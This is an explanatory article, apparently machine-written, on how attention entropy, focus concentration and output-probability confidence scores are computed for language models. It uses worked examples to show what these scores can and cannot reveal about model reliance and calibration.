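# Attention metrics for language models: what generation confidence, focus concentration, entropy and recency can and cannot show

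## How attention weights arise and where the metrics are taken

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next piece. Most current models descend from the transformer, a neural network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The transformer's central operation is attention, which uses explicit numerical weights to mix information from other parts of the text into the part the network is processing.

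Attention metrics summarize the attention weights. Focus concentration measures how much of the weight falls on a few places in the text, attention entropy measures how widely it spreads, and recency measures how much it favors nearby text. Engineers often report these metrics beside generation confidence, which is calculated from the model's next-token probabilities, and read the whole set as evidence of what the model "focused on" when it produced an answer. When Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, they already suggested that more interpretable models could be a side benefit of the design, because many of the weight patterns they inspected seemed to follow the grammar and meaning of the sentence.

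### From text to a next-token distribution

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or special markers. Each token occupies one position, and an embedding table turns it into a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers.

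Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position, so at any depth the vector equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. In some recent models the sum is more complicated. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI, describes a stream several times wider than each layer's input, with matrices that remix its parts from layer to layer.

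The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, which run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. Write $x_i$ for the vector that enters the layer at position $i$. A head computes three further vectors from it:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The query $q_i$ encodes what the head matches against at position $i$, the key $k_i$ encodes what the position offers for matching, and the value vector $v_i$ holds the information that the head would copy from there. To process position $i$, the head compares its query with the key of each position $j$ up to and including $i$:

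$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The division keeps the scores in a moderate range. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the components of the two vectors are independent with variance 1, their product has variance $d$; with their $d$ of 64, typical scores would be eight times too large, and the next step would push nearly all weight onto one position. That next step is the softmax function, which turns scores into shares:

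$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{n=1}^{i}\exp(s_{in})}$$

Each $\alpha_{ij}$ is an attention weight. All the weights that one head assigns from position $i$ form an attention row, and they sum to 1. The sum in the denominator stops at $i$ because of the causal mask: a model that learns to predict text must not draw on text that comes later, so the software sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, and their exponentials become zero. The head then forms the weighted sum of the value vectors, multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$:

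$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector at the last position into one score $z_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary. A second softmax turns these into the next-token distribution:

$$p(t) = \frac{\exp(z_t)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

Attention entropy, focus concentration and recency measures summarise the rows $\alpha_{i1}, \dots, \alpha_{ii}$, each of which divides one unit of weight among positions in the text. Generation confidence and output entropy summarise $p$, which divides one unit of probability among the tokens of the vocabulary. No formula relates the sharpness of an attention row to that of $p$, although both come from a softmax and so look alike on a dashboard. For example, a head in layer 5 can put 0.95 of its weight on a single comma while the final distribution is almost flat.

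### One row, worked through

In an invented example, an attention head is at the last token of the text "[BOS] The capital of France is the city", where [BOS] marks the start of the sequence. The last token can draw on all eight positions.

| Position | Token | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [BOS] | 2.89 | 18 | 0.60 |
| 2 | The | 0 | 1 | 0.033 |
| 3 | capital | 0 | 1 | 0.033 |
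| 4 | of | 0 | 1 | 0.033 |
| 5 | France | 1.79 | 6 | 0.20 |
| 6 | is | 0 | 1 | 0.033 |
| 7 | the | 0 | 1 | 0.033 |
| 8 | city | 0 | 1 | 0.033 |

The exponentials add up to 30, and each weight is one exponential divided by 30. Adding 100 to every score in the table would not change the weights, because only the differences between scores matter. The weights therefore show only how well each token matches the query relative to the other tokens. Even when a head's query matches nothing in the text, its weights still add up to 1, and in trained models much of that weight often falls on the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink.

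### How many numbers one pass produces

A model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer computes $L \times H \times n \times n$ weights for a text of $n$ tokens. Software that returns the weights keeps this structure. EasyDeL's documentation page *infra modeling outputs*, for example, lists one array per layer, indexed by text, head and two sequence positions. With the six layers of eight heads used in the 2017 base model, the eight-token example produces 3,072 entries. The causal mask fixes 1,344 of them at zero and leaves 1,728. Google's BERT has 144 heads (Kadem and Zheng, 2026, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*), so it computes 36 million weights for a text of 500 tokens. When a model writes an answer token by token, it caches the earlier keys and values, and each step adds one new row of weights per head.

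A single "focus score" combines many attention weights into one number, and the first choice is which heads to use and how to combine them. Suppose one head gives "France" a weight of 0.20 and a second head in the same layer gives it 0.02. The average over the two heads is 0.11 and the maximum is 0.20, and a report could present either number as "attention to France".

The measured concentration also depends on whether it is computed before or after averaging across heads. Suppose one head puts all its weight on "France" and another puts all its weight on "capital". Each row has a largest weight of 1.0, so the average concentration is 1.0. Averaging the two rows first gives a largest weight of 0.5, which makes the layer's attention look diffuse even though every head is fully concentrated.

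An average over query positions (the rows) includes rows in which the causal mask hides the token. "France" is at position 5, so rows 1 to 4 give it zero weight. If the head gives it 0.20 in each of the remaining four rows, its average is 0.20 over the rows that could see it and 0.10 over all eight. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) avoids this dilution by averaging only over the positions from the token onwards. Any such average is still inflated for early tokens, because row 1 must put 1.0 on [BOS] and row 2 has only two positions to divide its weight between. The statement "the model put 20 per cent of its attention on France" is therefore incomplete without the layer, the head, the query position and the averaging rule.

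### Where weight went and what would change the output

"This head gave 'France' a weight of 0.20" is a true description of the invented head, and we can check it by reading the row. "The model relied on 'France'" is a causal claim, meaning that the output would change if somebody changed or removed that word. To test that claim, we have to change the input or the computation (an intervention) and compare the outputs.

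In the example sentence, the head could give "France" a weight of 0.20 even though the next token hardly depends on the country. After "The capital of France is the city", a likely next token is "of", which is just as good a continuation if "Spain" replaces "France". The country matters for the token after that, which names the city, and there the same swap should change the answer from Paris to Madrid. The attention row at "city" doesn't show which of these predictions depends on the country.

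A word's attention weight does not fully determine its effect on the output. The weight multiplies a value vector, whose length and direction also affect what the head passes on. The result is added to the output of all the other heads and feed-forward layers, and later layers can undo it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons clear out information that earlier layers had written. The vector at a word's position can also hold information from other words. By the middle of the stack, the vector at "is" may hold information that an earlier head copied from "France". A later head that puts its weight on "is" can then pass on the country while its weight on "France" is close to zero, so a low weight does not prove that a word did not matter.

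Kadem and Zheng apply the same distinction to explanations. A picture of attention weights gives a factual account of what the model attended to, while removing a head tests what would have happened without it. Experiments by Cunningham and Muça Cirone support the need for such tests. They ranked tokens by four measures, set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero, and recorded how much worse four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters became at predicting text. Of the four measures, raw attention weights were the worst guide to which tokens mattered. The comparison left out sink tokens, so the heavy weight on the first token cannot alone explain this result.

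Interventions can also mislead when two heads do the same job. Removing either one changes little, so a researcher who tests them one at a time could conclude that the model needs neither.

### When the rows cannot be had

A customer using a closed model, which runs on its owner's servers, receives text and at most some of the output probabilities. The customer may be able to calculate generation confidence from these, but cannot see the attention rows. The model's design is often secret too. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) inventories 59 model releases from 14 families and includes an "undisclosed" label because some developers publish too little for outsiders to tell what kind of attention their model uses.

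Open models raise a more technical obstacle, because the software may never store the full matrix of attention weights. For one head, this matrix has $n^2$ entries, which take up 20 gigabytes at 100,000 tokens and two bytes per entry. *FlashAttention* (2022) avoids building it. The method loads keys and values in blocks into the graphics chip's fast memory, updates the output along with a running maximum and a running sum for the softmax, and discards each block's scores after use. It computes the exact attention output but keeps no row of weights. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, report that routines of this type are the default in vLLM and SGLang, two common programs for serving models.

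A researcher who runs the model on their own machine can recover the rows. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, the guide to a widely used model library, lists PyTorch's optimised attention function as the default. Users can switch to a plain implementation named "eager", which stores the matrix but scales poorly with length. Blum and colleagues instead modified the fast routine to export the weights above a chosen threshold. This adds little overhead but omits the smaller weights. With a threshold of 0.05, the example row would shrink to 0.60 and 0.20, and the missing fifth of the weight would lower any entropy computed from the list without correcting for it.

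Many models of 2026 do not compute the full row of attention weights. In a sliding-window layer, each token can attend only to the most recent tokens. If the invented head had a window of four tokens and the same scores, [BOS] would drop out, the exponentials would add up to 9, and the weight on "France" would rise from 0.20 to 0.67, even though the match between query and key would be unchanged. Sparse attention has a similar effect because it selects some entries and the softmax divides the weight among only those.

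DeepSeek's models go further and compress the cache entries themselves. In *DeepSeek-V4*, one entry stands for several tokens, so each attention weight applies to a group of tokens rather than a single token. The smaller model in that series, V4-Flash, has 41 layers with access to the whole context, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). In 21 of them, a selector picks the top 512 entries. The other 20 use a cache compressed 128 to 1, which reduces a million-token context to about 7,800 entries. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes V4-Flash's successor, which has 40 layers, two with sliding windows and 38 with compressed sparse attention.

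Linear attention has no row of attention weights in the sense used here. The layer compresses past tokens into a fixed-size state that it updates with every token, and Tan and colleagues note that individual past tokens can then no longer be retrieved directly. The simplest version also has no softmax, so any coefficients reconstructed for past tokens may be negative and need not sum to 1.

Developers usually combine linear layers with full-attention layers. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has three linear layers for every full-attention layer. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports 10 full-attention layers out of 40, 12 out of 48 and 15 out of 60 in three sizes of the model. Nvidia's Nemotron-H has a smaller share of attention layers, with 4 alongside 24 recurrent layers in its 8-billion-parameter version.

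The ratio of three linear layers to one attention layer has some experimental support. *What Broke & Why* (2026) cites tests behind Kimi Linear, another hybrid, in which this ratio gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 5.65, compared with 5.77 for attention alone and 5.70 for a ratio of seven to one. It also reports that removing the linear layers made perplexity more than 35,000 times worse, while removing the attention layers made it about 82 times worse. Either removal ruins the model, and there are three times as many linear layers, so these figures do not compare the importance of individual layers. Still, an attention metric on such a hybrid covers only a quarter of the layers and omits the ones whose removal did the most damage.

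## Generation confidence: what the output probabilities measure

Generation confidence can refer to any of several scores computed from the next-token distribution $p$, and two of them can rank the same pair of predictions in opposite order.

### Scores for one prediction

The simplest score is the probability of the chosen token, $p(t)$. Its negative logarithm, $-\ln p(t)$, is the surprisal, which is zero for a certain token and grows as the token becomes less likely. The margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities. Output entropy takes in the whole distribution. It is the average surprisal of all tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities:

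$$H = -\sum_t p(t)\ln p(t)$$

Varentropy is the variance of the surprisal around that average:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \sum_t p(t)\,(\ln p(t))^2 - H^2$$

Surprisal and entropy are in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and must continue "The capital of France is the city". The table compares three distributions it might produce.

| | Clear favorite | Two-way tie | Flat |
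|---|---|---|---|
| "of" | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| "that" | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| "where" | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| "with" | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Surprisal of "of" | 0.36 | 0.73 | 1.39 |
| Margin | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Output entropy | 0.94 | 0.86 | 1.39 |
| Varentropy | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0 |

Confidence measured by top probability or margin is higher when one token is clearly the most likely than when two tokens tie. Confidence measured by output entropy is slightly higher for the tie, because the tied tokens leave almost no probability for the other two. A report that gives "confidence" without naming the score could therefore support either ranking.

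Varentropy is the hardest of these scores to interpret. It is large when a likely token sits beside a long tail of unlikely ones. For example, if one token has probability 0.5 and a thousand others share the rest equally, entropy is 4.15 nats and varentropy is 11.9. *LogitScope* (Ahmed, Ong and DeLuca, 2026) presents an open-source tool that computes these scores, except the margin, at every token. It interprets high entropy together with high varentropy as a sign that the model is choosing among several distinct alternatives. The formula doesn't support that interpretation in general, because two tokens with probability exactly 0.5 have the same surprisal and therefore zero varentropy.

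### Scores for a whole answer

An answer usually has many tokens. Multiplying their probabilities gives the probability of the exact sequence, which shrinks as the text gets longer. Three tokens at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 multiply to 0.36, and ten tokens at 0.9 each multiply to 0.35, although the model was more confident at almost every step of the longer answer. The mean log-probability removes this effect of length, and perplexity is its exponential with the sign reversed:

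$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(y_i)\right)$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer, and $p(y_i)$ is the probability the model gave it at that step. The short answer has a perplexity of 1.41 and the long one 1.11.

Any average also hides how the uncertainty is distributed. Ahmed and colleagues ran a small model, SmolLM2-135M-Instruct, over the 320-token preamble of the US Declaration of Independence. The arithmetic mean of the token probabilities was 0.55, but the perplexity was 11.75, equivalent to a geometric mean probability of only 0.085. A few very unlikely tokens greatly lower the geometric mean but hardly change the arithmetic mean. Reversing the word order raised mean entropy from 1.70 to 6.33 and perplexity to 1,834, so the scores clearly respond to broken language. The paper also proposes using high entropy and varentropy as a warning of invented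 facts, but it does not test that use.

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, sampled 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested perplexity as a way to pick the best one. On mathematics problems of medium to high difficulty, it tended to select responses that contained no answer. Many of these had fallen into repetition, and repeated text has low perplexity because it is easy to predict.

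### Self-certainty and "Deep Think with Confidence"

Kang and colleagues proposed a different score, self-certainty, which measures how far the distribution lies from a flat one. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, its value at one position is

$$-\frac{1}{V}\sum_{t}\ln\big(V\,p(t)\big)$$

and the score of an answer is the average over its positions. In the four-token example, the flat distribution scores 0, the clear favorite 0.43 and the two-way tie 0.94. The tie wins because the formula gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight, however improbable it is. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, self-certainty depends almost entirely on how thoroughly the model has ruled out the unlikely ones.

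In their experiments, self-certainty kept improving the choice among answers as the number of samples grew to 64, while perplexity and the other scores levelled off or got worse after 16. But picking the most self-certain response was still less accurate than taking a majority vote. With 64 responses per problem on the MATH benchmark, the most self-certain response was right 56.7 per cent of the time and the majority vote 63.4 per cent. Weighting the votes by self-certainty raised this to 64.1 per cent.

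Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, restricted the average to the $k$ most likely tokens:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln P_i(j)$$

$P_i(j)$ is the $j$-th highest probability at position $i$, and their code requests the top 20. Higher values of $C_i$ mean more confidence, even though the formula looks like an average surprisal. As *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) explains, a peaked distribution makes the lower-ranked tokens less likely, which raises $C_i$. The score does not depend on which token the model sampled, so if the model draws an improbable token from a peaked distribution, both the token confidence and the surprisal are high.

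Group confidence is the average of $C_i$ over a sliding window of, for example, 2,048 tokens. The lowest group confidence in a reasoning trace (one worked solution, from first step to answer) marks its least certain stretch, which an average over the full trace could hide. Fu and colleagues kept the 10% of traces whose lowest group confidence was highest and took a vote among their answers. Over 20 combinations of model and mathematics contest, this beat an ordinary majority vote in 12, by up to 9.4 percentage points, and did worse in eight, by up to 4.7. The average gain was 1.2 points. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to problems on which the most confident traces agreed on a wrong answer.

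The results also depend on where in the trace confidence is measured. Fu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 83.0 per cent for majority voting across 23 combinations. Filtering by confidence in the last tenth of each trace raised it to 84.6, and filtering by the first tenth lowered it to 81.9. The paper's best-known figure, 99.9 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B on the AIME 2025 contest, comes from filtering by the last 2,048 tokens. On another contest, HMMT 2025, the same filter reduced that model's accuracy from 92.9 to 88.9. The paper's evidence is stronger for using confidence to save computation. Stopping low-confidence traces early cut the tokens generated on AIME 2025 by 84.7 per cent with no loss of accuracy.

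### Several right continuations, and one fluent wrong one

All these scores measure uncertainty about the next token, which can reflect uncertainty about wording rather than facts. For example, if a model assigns a probability of 0.5 each to "Paris" and "The" as the first word of an answer, the output entropy is 0.69 nats, even though both continuations may lead to the same correct statement.

*Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation* (Flores, Ernst and Cheung, 2025) makes the same point about whole sequences, that a model may divide its probability among many answers because they are all valid. It proposes confidence scores that allow for this using only the model's probabilities, and reports better calibration for two older models, BART and Flan-T5, on summarization, translation and question answering. Self-certainty also penalizes a tie only slightly, because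 it measures how little probability is left for everything else. But it would penalize a tie between "Paris" and "Lyon" just as slightly, although one of those is false.

Semantic entropy separates the two kinds of tie. The method samples several answers, puts those with the same meaning into one group, and computes the entropy over the groups:

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{g} P(g)\ln P(g)$$

where $P(g)$ is the total probability of the answers in group $g$, or simply their share of the samples. Suppose ten samples contain "Paris" five times, "It is Paris" three times and "The capital is Paris" twice. The entropy over the exact strings is 1.03 nats, and the semantic entropy is zero. If the samples are five times "Paris" and five times "Lyon", both entropies are 0.69. Entropy over strings makes the factual disagreement look like the lesser uncertainty, and grouping by meaning corrects that. Ahmed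 and colleagues note the price: the grouping needs an external model and much more computation.

Grouping doesn't help when the model is consistently wrong. Ten samples that all name Lyon also have a semantic entropy of zero. Pretraining can produce such errors because it rewards the model for predicting text accurately, whether or not the text is true. If nine in ten passages repeat the same mistake, the model predicts them best by giving the mistake a probability of 0.9.

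*Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues, 2026) tested four models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, a benchmark for distinguishing truthful answers from merely plausible ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was by far the most confident, with an average top probability of 0.970 and an average margin of 0.957. It also had the highest share of what the paper counts as accurately classified best answers, but that share was only 21 per cent. Its answers averaged 26 tokens, while those of Qwen3-1.7B averaged 431, so some of the difference in confidence between the models may come from the kind of text they wrote.

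### Calibration

Calibration connects a confidence score to the frequency of being right. A score is calibrated if, among all answers with a confidence of 0.8, 80 per cent are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *CALIBER* (2026) defines by sorting $n$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ according to their confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

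Suppose a model gives ten answers with a confidence of 0.95, of which seven are right, and ten with a confidence of 0.55, of which five are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.25 and 0.05, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is their average, 0.15.

A confidence score can have a low ECE and still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 90% of the time and assigns 0.9 confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. *CALIBER* therefore separates calibration from failure prediction, which measures whether wrong answers receive lower scores. ECE also depends on the number of bins, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns.

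Base models, which have only learned to predict text, are often reasonably well calibrated, at least on multiple-choice questions. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reviews evidence that post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, makes calibration worse even when accuracy improves. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) examines the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1, a version trained on example instructions, and a version further trained on human preferences. Its theory predicts that base models that answer directly are calibrated over the meanings of their answers, and its measurements support this even for models of a billion parameters or fewer, though post-training can break that calibration.

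Further training can make a model overconfident, and a small calculation shows one reason. Suppose answer A is right for 70 per cent of a certain type of question, B is right for the rest, and nothing in the question shows which. Pretraining penalizes the model by the surprisal of the true token, which is the negative natural log of the probability the model gave it. The expected penalty is 0.61 if the model gives A a probability of 0.70 and 1.39 if it gives A 0.99, so pretraining favours the probability that matches the frequency. Now suppose that further training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model picks A with probability $q$, its expected reward is $0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 1$, when the model is certain of A but still wrong 30 per cent of the time.

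*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) tested five model families on four multiple-choice datasets and found that many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one label. Their confidence is therefore almost the same for every question and cannot identify unreliable answers. The Mistral models were an exception. Calibration error was also much higher on tasks that need several steps of reasoning, such as the mathematics set GSM8K, than on the factual questions of MMLU. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) uses a reward that depends on more than correctness. It also rewards a right answer for agreeing in meaning with the model's other samples and a wrong answer for disagreeing with them.

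Written reasoning can have a similar effect. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, base models were calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately but not when they reasoned first. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compared the two conditions in vision-language models. For InternVL3-9B on the visual mathematics set MathVista, reasoning raised the ECE of a probability-based score from 0.047 to 0.200. For Gemma3-4B, the error rose on three datasets and fell on a fourth, which tests pet breed identification. The calibration of agreement between repeated samples improved with reasoning in all 16 comparisons. A likely explanation is that the written reasoning almost determines the final answer. The answer's probability then reflects how well it fits that reasoning, and only a new sample can show that the model might have reasoned differently.

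Confidence also depends on the wording of the prompt. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 varied more between paraphrases of the same question than the base version did.

Published figures for the large closed models often measure the confidence that a model states in words rather than its generation confidence. *MSQA* (2026) asked models culturally specific questions in several languages and found an ECE of 34.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting, 39.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 58.9 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The paper calls GPT-5.2's calibration reasonable, which is too favourable a description of an average gap of 34 points. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation between stated confidence and accuracy of 0.94 for five reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. More than 90 per cent of the non-reasoning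 models' stated confidence values were multiples of five. Neither study measured token probabilities, so their results do not carry over to generation confidence.

### Changing the confidence but not the prediction

Confidence can also change while the predicted token stays the same. Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0 before the final softmax. Their probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the entropy is 0.44 nats. Setting the sampling temperature to 2 halves every score, which changes the probabilities to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and raises the entropy to 0.83 nats, but leaves the order of the tokens unchanged.

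*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) showed that language models contain neurons that do something similar. It studied these "entropy neurons" in the last feed-forward layer of models from GPT-2 to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. They add large values to the residual stream, but in directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. Just before that matrix, a normalization step divides the whole vector by its overall size. The added values increase the divisor, which shrinks the rest of the vector and therefore the scores of all tokens.

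Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of web text followed by an exact copy, which the model predicts with high confidence. When they held one entropy neuron at its average level from the first half, output entropy during the copy fell by up to 70%. The neuron had been keeping the model less confident, which raises the loss slightly when the prediction is right and lowers it a lot when a confident prediction is wrong. Two models can thus favor the same token but give it different probabilities because they scale their final scores differently. Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that move the output towards or away from overall word frequencies in the training text.

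### "Confidence" as a property of a head

Research on attention heads uses "confidence" differently, to mean a head's largest attention weight in each row, averaged over many rows. In the worked row of the previous section, the largest weight was 0.60, on the marker that opens the text, so that row would contribute 0.60 to the average. This measure describes how concentrated the head's attention is and involves no prediction. It belongs with focus concentration, and a dashboard should label it "head confidence" or, more plainly, "mean maximum attention weight". The two kinds of confidence do not always change together. In all four small models that Adeseye and colleagues studied, attention became more spread out towards the end of the answers, while output entropy fell in two models and rose in the other two.

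### Where the 0.90 came from

A model given a passage about France and asked for the capital may answer "Paris" with a probability of 0.90. The answer may come from the passage or from what the model memorized in training. The 0.90 does not show which, because the next-token distribution is the final output of all the layers and does not show what each input contributed.

A passage that contradicts common knowledge can show more. Suppose the user replaces the passage with a story in which France has moved its capital to Lyon, and asks what the capital is according to the text. The table gives invented results for two models.

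| Prompt | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | Paris, 0.90 | Paris, 0.90 |
| Passage that names Paris | Paris, 0.90 | Paris, 0.90 |
| Passage that names Lyon | Paris, 0.90 | Lyon, 0.90 |

The confidence is identical in all six runs. Only the answers to the altered passage show that the second model follows the text and the first ignores it. In a real model, the conflict might also lower the probability, say from 0.90 to 0.60. That drop would be evidence that the passage had an effect, but detecting it requires comparing two runs. A single 0.60 could equally come from a hard question or a choice between two wordings.

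The result of the comparison also depends on how the passage is changed. When the passage names Paris, deleting it leaves the second model's answer unchanged, because the model also has the fact in memory, but rewriting the passage to name Lyon changes the answer. A researcher would therefore conclude from deletion that the model did not need the passage, but from replacement that the passage determined the answer.

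## Attention entropy and focus concentration: how spread out the weights are

The entropy formula of the previous section also works for an attention row, because its weights sum to 1 as probabilities do. Write $a_1, \dots, a_N$ for the weights that a head assigns from one position to the $N$ positions it can see. The Shannon entropy of the row is

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j \ln a_j$$

where a weight of zero adds nothing to the sum. If one position holds all the weight, the entropy is zero. If every position holds $1/N$, the entropy reaches its maximum of $\ln N$.

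In the worked row at "city", the marker [BOS] has a weight of 0.60, "France" has 0.20, and six other tokens have 0.033 each. The marker contributes 0.31 nats, "France" 0.32 and the six others together 0.68, for a total of 1.31. Those six tokens have a fifth of the weight but contribute more than half of the entropy, so Shannon entropy is sensitive to a long tail of small weights.

Researchers often convert entropy into a number that is easier to read. Dividing by the maximum gives normalized entropy, $H/\ln N$, which runs from 0 to 1 and is 1.31/2.08 = 0.63 for the example row. Taking the exponential gives the effective number of positions, $e^H$, which is 3.7 here. Equal weights on 3.7 positions, if that were possible, would have the same entropy. The effective number describes how spread out the row's weights are, not a specific set of tokens.

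### Peaks and tails

Squaring the weights before adding them up gives more influence to the large ones. The 2-Rényi entropy does this:

$$H_2 = -\ln \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j^2$$

For the example row, the squares add up to 0.407, which gives 0.90 nats and $e^{0.90}$ = 2.5 effective positions. The six minor tokens now contribute less than 2 per cent of the sum. The sum of squares is also the chance that two random draws, with the weights as probabilities, pick the same position.

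The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of squares, taken over a whole attention matrix $A$ with entries $a_{ij}$:

$$\|A\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^2}$$

The Frobenius norm of the attention weights rises as attention becomes more concentrated. For a single row, it carries the same information as 2-Rényi entropy, and the example row has a norm of 0.64. For a whole matrix, it also depends on the number of rows. With 2,048 rows and a causal mask, the norm is 2.9 if every row spreads its weight evenly over the positions it can attend to, and 45 if every row puts all its weight on one position.

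Other measures start from the sorted weights. The maximum weight is the simplest, and its average over many rows is the "head confidence" of the previous section. The top-$k$ share adds up the $k$ largest weights. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, compares all the weights with one another. If $a_{(1)} \le \dots \le a_{(N)}$ are the weights from smallest to largest, then

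$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N}(2r-N-1)\,a_{(r)}$$

It is 0 for equal weights and $1 - 1/N$ when one position holds everything.

These measures can rank the same two rows differently by concentration. The table compares the example row with an invented row that also covers eight positions but puts nearly all its weight on three.

| | Example row | Three-token row |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.60, 0.20, six of 0.033 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20, five of 0 |
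| Shannon entropy | 1.31 | 1.05 |
| Normalized entropy | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Effective positions (Shannon) | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 2-Rényi entropy | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| Effective positions (2-Rényi) | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Maximum weight | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Top-2 share | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Top-3 share | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Norm of the row | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The three-token row is more concentrated by Shannon entropy, the top-3 share and the Gini coefficient, because it has no tail. The example row is more concentrated by 2-Rényi entropy, the maximum weight and the norm, because it has the higher peak, and the two rows tie on the top-2 share. The tail matters for estimating how many cached tokens a head could do without, while the peak matters for finding heads with a single dominant target. If a report gives only a "focus score", readers can't tell which of these it measured.

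### Any shuffle gives the same number

All these measures stay exactly the same when the weights change places. Let $\pi$ be any reordering of the positions. Shannon entropy, 2-Rényi entropy and the norm each depend on a sum of the form $\sum_j f(a_j)$, with $f(a) = -a \ln a$ or $f(a) = a^2$. Since the order of the terms does not affect a sum,

$$\sum_j f(a_{\pi(j)}) = \sum_j f(a_j)$$

Shuffling the weights across positions doesn't change the maximum weight, the top-$k$ share or the Gini coefficient, because they depend only on the sorted list of weights. Normalized entropy also depends on the number of positions, $N$, which shuffling doesn't change either.

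The example row has one weight of 0.60, one of 0.20 and six of 0.033. There are 56 ways to assign these weights to the eight tokens. "France" gets 0.60 in seven of them, 0.20 in seven and 0.033 in 42. All 56 rows have an entropy of 1.31 nats and 3.7 effective positions. The head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so it would generally differ between arrangements, but every concentration measure would stay the same.

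A concentration measure describes how many positions share the weight, but not which positions they are or whether they are relevant to the question. Suppose a head puts 0.60 of its weight on the sentence that contains the answer. After an edit to the prompt, it puts 0.60 on a sentence about the weather instead, and all the weights keep the same values but in different positions. The entropy would not change.

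*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) states the same limit and works around it by reporting a rank correlation alongside entropy and top-$k$ share. The study examines how further training changes a model's attention at context lengths of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, with 300 examples at each length. It feeds every model the reference answer, so that all models process identical text, and computes the metrics on the attention rows that predict the first three tokens of that answer. The rank correlation compares weights token by token, and it falls when different tokens receive high attention or when their ranking changes. It can therefore detect a shift from the right sentence to the wrong one, but it shows only that the targets changed, so a person still has to look at them to judge whether they improved.

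Entropy doesn't measure how far away the attended positions are, so distance needs a separate measure. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, measured both for each head of an image model. They point out that a head with low entropy could be attending to an immediate neighbor or to a distant patch of the image, and that only the distance tells these apart.

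### Longer contexts

Many comparisons involve texts of different lengths, and the measures respond to length in different ways. Take a head that always puts half of its weight on one token and spreads the other half evenly over the $m$ remaining tokens. Its Shannon entropy is

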